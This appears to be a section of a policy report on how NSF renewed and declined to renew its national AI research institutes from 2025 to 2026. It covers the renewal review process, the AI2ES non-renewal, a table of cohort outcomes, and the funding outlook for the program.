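By 2025 the seven institutes of the 2020 cohort were reaching the end of their five-year awards, so NSF could shrink the program without terminating any awards. According to public announcements, NSF has since renewed seven institutes from the first two cohorts and turned down one. The outcome for the other ten is unknown.

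### How an institute gets a second term

NSF did not mention renewal in its call for the 2021 institutes, but it wrote a renewal review into at least one of their cooperative agreements. NSF's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing & Communication Foundations; Notice of Meeting* (2025), published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gives the schedule for TILOS, UC San Diego's optimization institute. The review was to take place online over three days in the fourth year of the award:

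1. On June 2, 2025, NSF would brief the reviewers in private.
2. On June 3, the institute's leaders would present its research, teaching and work with industry. The reviewers would also meet students and postdoctoral researchers, spend an hour discussing renewal, and hand over written questions.
3. On June 4, TILOS would answer the questions. The reviewers would then spend seven hours on their report and present a summary.

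The reviewers advise NSF, which makes the decision. NSF held the review about 17 months before the award was due to end, which gave it time to decide and TILOS time to plan. NSF signed the notice on May 8, when it was terminating hundreds of grants and about to abolish its divisions, so the renewal process evidently continued through the worst of the cuts.

The later steps are less certain. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, attributes a fuller timetable to NSF guidance. According to the post, the institute submits a renewal proposal with its fourth annual review or by the end of October in its fifth year. Outside experts then assess the proposal, possibly with access to the institute's past evaluation reports, and NSF decides within about six months.

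The timetable is a rough guide at best. The October deadline makes little sense for TILOS, whose award was due to end on October 31 of its fifth year. The post also has other errors, as it puts a 2021 institute in the 2020 cohort and overlooks three renewals.

When NSF renews an institute, it issues a new award with its own number. The original award's record will therefore show an expiry, and anyone who checks only that record could mistake the renewal for a closure.

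### The awards of July 2025

NSF's $100 million announcement on July 29, 2025 covered five institutes and a hub. Three of the institutes came from the 2020 cohort:

- The University of Texas at Austin's Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning studies the mathematics behind generative AI. In its second term it will extend this work to protein engineering and medical imaging.
- The University of Colorado Boulder's Institute for Student-AI Teaming has built two AI partners that help groups of pupils work together. NSF credited its tools and lessons with reaching more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. The institute will next develop a semester-long course on AI literacy.
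- The University of Illinois's Molecule Maker Lab Institute uses AI to speed up the discovery of molecules for medicines, materials and clean energy.

The two new institutes were Cornell's, which uses AI to discover materials, and Brown's, which works on safer and more adaptable AI assistants. The hub, AIVO, began as a pilot in 2022 under the University of California, Davis. It holds an annual conference, helps institutes find collaborators and publicises their work.

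NSF did not say how it had divided the money. UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI to Support Breakthroughs* puts the Texas institute's award at $20 million over five years, and the Colorado award has the same planned total. If all five institutes received that much, nothing would be left for the hub, so either NSF rounded the announced total or at least one institute received less. Either way, well over half the money probably went to keeping existing institutes open.

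The new institutes are also weaker evidence of the administration's enthusiasm than they appear. NSF linked them to the AI Action Plan, but it began selecting them long before the White House released the plan. Cornell's institute matches the materials theme in NSF's 2023 call, and Brown's probably belongs to another theme in that call, "Strengthening AI". According to USC's notice to its researchers, full proposals for both themes were due by May 17, 2024, under the previous administration. The Trump administration chose to let this inherited competition finish, but it had not started one of its own.

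The total of 29 institutes is also not a good measure of the program's health. It counts every institute announced since 2020, including any that lose their funding, so it would stay the same even if NSF stopped renewing institutes altogether.

### AI2ES, the institute that NSF did not renew

The University of Oklahoma led AI2ES, a 2020-cohort institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography. Its researchers worked with forecasters to develop AI predictions that forecasters could understand and trust. In 2025 NSF declined to renew the institute for a second term. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* quotes its director, Amy McGovern, as saying that the decision "destroys AI2ES".

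McGovern said the main loss would be collaboration. The institute had brought together researchers from seven universities who would not normally have worked together, and she did not think smaller grants to one or two people could replace that.

The institute also trained students. At Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, one of the partners, the award had supported about 50 students, who gave more than 100 presentations as first authors. Ten of the students came from a community college where the institute had recruited. Philippe Tissot, who led the work at Corpus Christi, said almost all the students were American. That makes the decision awkward for an administration that wants to train an American AI workforce.

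McGovern and Tissot had a stake in the award. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, had less at stake but was also worried. He expected the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, to lose a source of trained recruits. He doubted that NOAA could easily build a similar institute itself, and thought forecasters might come to rely more on private companies. Nobody has yet measured the losses these three people predicted.

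NSF gave FedScoop no reason for the decision. A spokesperson praised the early institutes and said that "additional award actions remain possible, subject to appropriations."

AI2ES received a one-year no-cost extension, which should have ended by about autumn 2026. In September 2026, Granted described the institute as preparing to close, but its post seems to be based on the interviews from 2025. It is unclear whether AI2ES has closed, found other money or obtained more time.

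There are three plausible explanations for NSF's decision.

AI2ES may have lost on merit in peer review. NSF has renewed the other four institutes it funded in 2020, and one rejection in five would not be unusual in a real competition. But the reviews are not public, so there is no way to tell whether reviewers ranked AI2ES below the others.

NSF was facing a proposal to halve its budget, and it cited appropriations in its reply to FedScoop. The MIT-led physics institute, also from 2020, was missing from the July 2025 awards too. MIT announced its renewal in June 2026, five months after Congress settled NSF's budget, so NSF may have postponed some decisions until it knew how much money it had. That would explain a delay for AI2ES, but not why NSF later funded the MIT institute but apparently not the Oklahoma one. NSF also had enough money to start two new institutes in July 2025, although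 it may have reserved those funds for the themes in its 2023 call.

The White House was trying to cut climate research across the government, including by closing NOAA's research office, and AI2ES had "climate" in its name. But NSF had just proposed a large increase in AI spending in the geosciences, and Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that AI would be "an accelerant" for weather forecasting. The administration may have objected to climate research while supporting AI for weather, and AI2ES did both kinds of work.

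A shortage of money is the least convincing of the three as a full explanation. Choosing between the other two is much harder, and both could be true, since reviewers might have rated all five institutes highly and left NSF officials to choose among them by subject. The reviewers' report and NSF's internal record of the decision would probably settle the question.

### Outcomes for the 2020 and 2021 cohorts

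The table covers the 18 institutes in the first two cohorts, and its dates are those of the public announcements. NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023) presented these institutes to Congress as a network with an "initial" five years of funding.

| Institute | Lead university | Outcome | Amount over five years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2020 cohort** | | | | |
| Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) | Texas at Austin | Renewed | $20 million | July 2025 |
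| Student-AI Teaming (iSAT) | Colorado Boulder | Renewed | $20 million | July 2025 |
| Molecule Maker Lab (MMLI) | Illinois | Renewed | Unknown | July 2025 |
| AI and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) | MIT | Renewed | $24.9 million | June 2026 |
| Weather, climate and oceans (AI2ES) | Oklahoma | Not renewed | – | 2025 |
| Food systems (AIFS), USDA-funded | UC Davis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
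| Farming (AIFARMS), USDA-funded | Illinois | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **2021 cohort** | | | | |
| Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT) | Georgia Tech | Renewed | $20 million | September 2026 |
| Adult learning (AI-ALOE) | Georgia Tech | Renewed | $18.4 million | October 2026 |
| Dynamic Systems | Washington | Renewed | $20 million | October 2026 |
| Optimization at scale (TILOS) | UC San Diego | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
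| AI in education (EngageAI) | North Carolina State | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Care for older adults (AI-CARING) | Georgia Tech | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Computing infrastructure (ICICLE) | Ohio State | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wireless networks (AI-EDGE) | Ohio State | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mobile networks (Athena) | Duke | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agriculture (AgAID), USDA-funded | Washington State | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
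| Crop resilience (AIIRA), USDA-funded | Iowa State | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An "unknown" does not mean that NSF or USDA refused a renewal. Seven renewals and one refusal don't give a reliable success rate, because universities advertise renewals and have little reason to publicise refusals. The news about AI2ES, for example, first came out on Gerard's weather blog. NSF has renewed at least seven and at most 13 of the 14 institutes it funds. Its renewals don't indicate whether the four USDA institutes will be renewed.

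The renewed institutes' funding has mostly stayed the same in cash terms, so it has fallen after inflation. The exception is the MIT-led institute, IAIFI, whose funding NSF raised from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. Much of that increase probably only offsets inflation since 2020, and IAIFI must now share the money with Boston University, which has joined its four original partners.

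Partners in a renewed institute can still lose funding. Tang (2026) reported in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute* that the University of Southern California would receive $5.6 million of AI4OPT's new award, more than double its previous share. The total is about the same as before, so the other participants together must have lost roughly $2.5 million or more.

NSF still funds AI for education, even as it puts more emphasis on AI for scientific discovery. AI-ALOE develops AI tools for adult learners, and in its second term it will focus on helping them adapt their skills to new jobs. Johnson (2026) reported in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission* that AI-ALOE's tools had reached more than 50,000 learners in the first five years. The institute hopes to reach up to 370,000 over both terms.

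Two institutes with clean energy applications were also renewed. AI4OPT will study how electrical grids can cope with more renewable power and with demand from data centres. The Dynamic Systems institute's methods could help engineers design wind turbines as well as aircraft, according to UH News' *$20M grant renews UH role in AI research to improve engineering design* (2026). But clean energy is only one application of these institutes' work, whereas AI2ES focused entirely on weather and climate.

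NSF has also stayed involved since making the awards. In mid-November 2026, its staff opened AI4OPT's planning retreat in Atlanta, where the institute's leaders set goals for the next one, three and five years.

### No new call, but a new institute

NSF has not published a call for new institutes since NSF 23-610 in 2023. In mid-November 2026, NSF's program page still described the themes from that call and listed awards as expected in 2024 and 2025. More than two and a half years have passed since the last deadline.

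The cost of renewals could explain the pause. At about $4 million a year each, renewing all 14 NSF-funded institutes from the first two cohorts would cost $56 million a year. The whole program, without USDA's share, cost an estimated $61 million in 2024. Unless the program's budget grows, NSF can't easily keep its older institutes and also start many new ones. The pause is therefore only weak evidence that NSF wants to wind the program down.

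NSF funded a new institute in 2026. University of Florida's *UF researchers join new NSF-funded AI institute* describes a $21.5 million, five-year award for the NSF AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation, led by the University of Delaware. The other members are Florida, Delaware State, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania. The institute's researchers will develop AI that interprets patients' data and adapts their rehabilitation, particularly for people who have trouble controlling their movements. Some of the work will use brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain signals into commands for a machine.

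Florida's announcement doesn't name the competition that produced the award. The 2023 call is the most likely candidate. NSF planned five awards under it: up to two in astronomy, one in materials and at least two in "Strengthening AI". The two astronomy institutes and Cornell's account for three, Brown's is probably the fourth, and Delaware's would be the fifth. Rehabilitation was not a theme, but human-AI cooperation could plausibly count as strengthening AI.

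The main objections to linking the award to the 2023 call are its size and timing. The call set a maximum of $20 million, and Florida announced the institute more than two years after the deadline for proposals. The award could still have come from that call, because a partner or another NSF program could have added money, and NSF was generally slow to make awards in 2026. But the link remains a guess. If it is wrong, NSF can create institutes under this program without an open call, and the missing solicitation matters less than it seems.

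### When the 2023 cohort's awards end

NSF announced the 2023 cohort on May 4, 2023, according to NSF AIVO's *NSF announces 7 new national artificial intelligence research institutes*. NSF's call offered terms of four to five years, so the awards should end in 2027 or 2028. The award for TRAILS, the Maryland-led institute, runs until May 2028. The exact end dates of the other six are unknown, but most probably also end in 2028, since five years is the usual term.

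If NSF follows the same schedule as it did for TILOS, it will review TRAILS for renewal by about May 2027.
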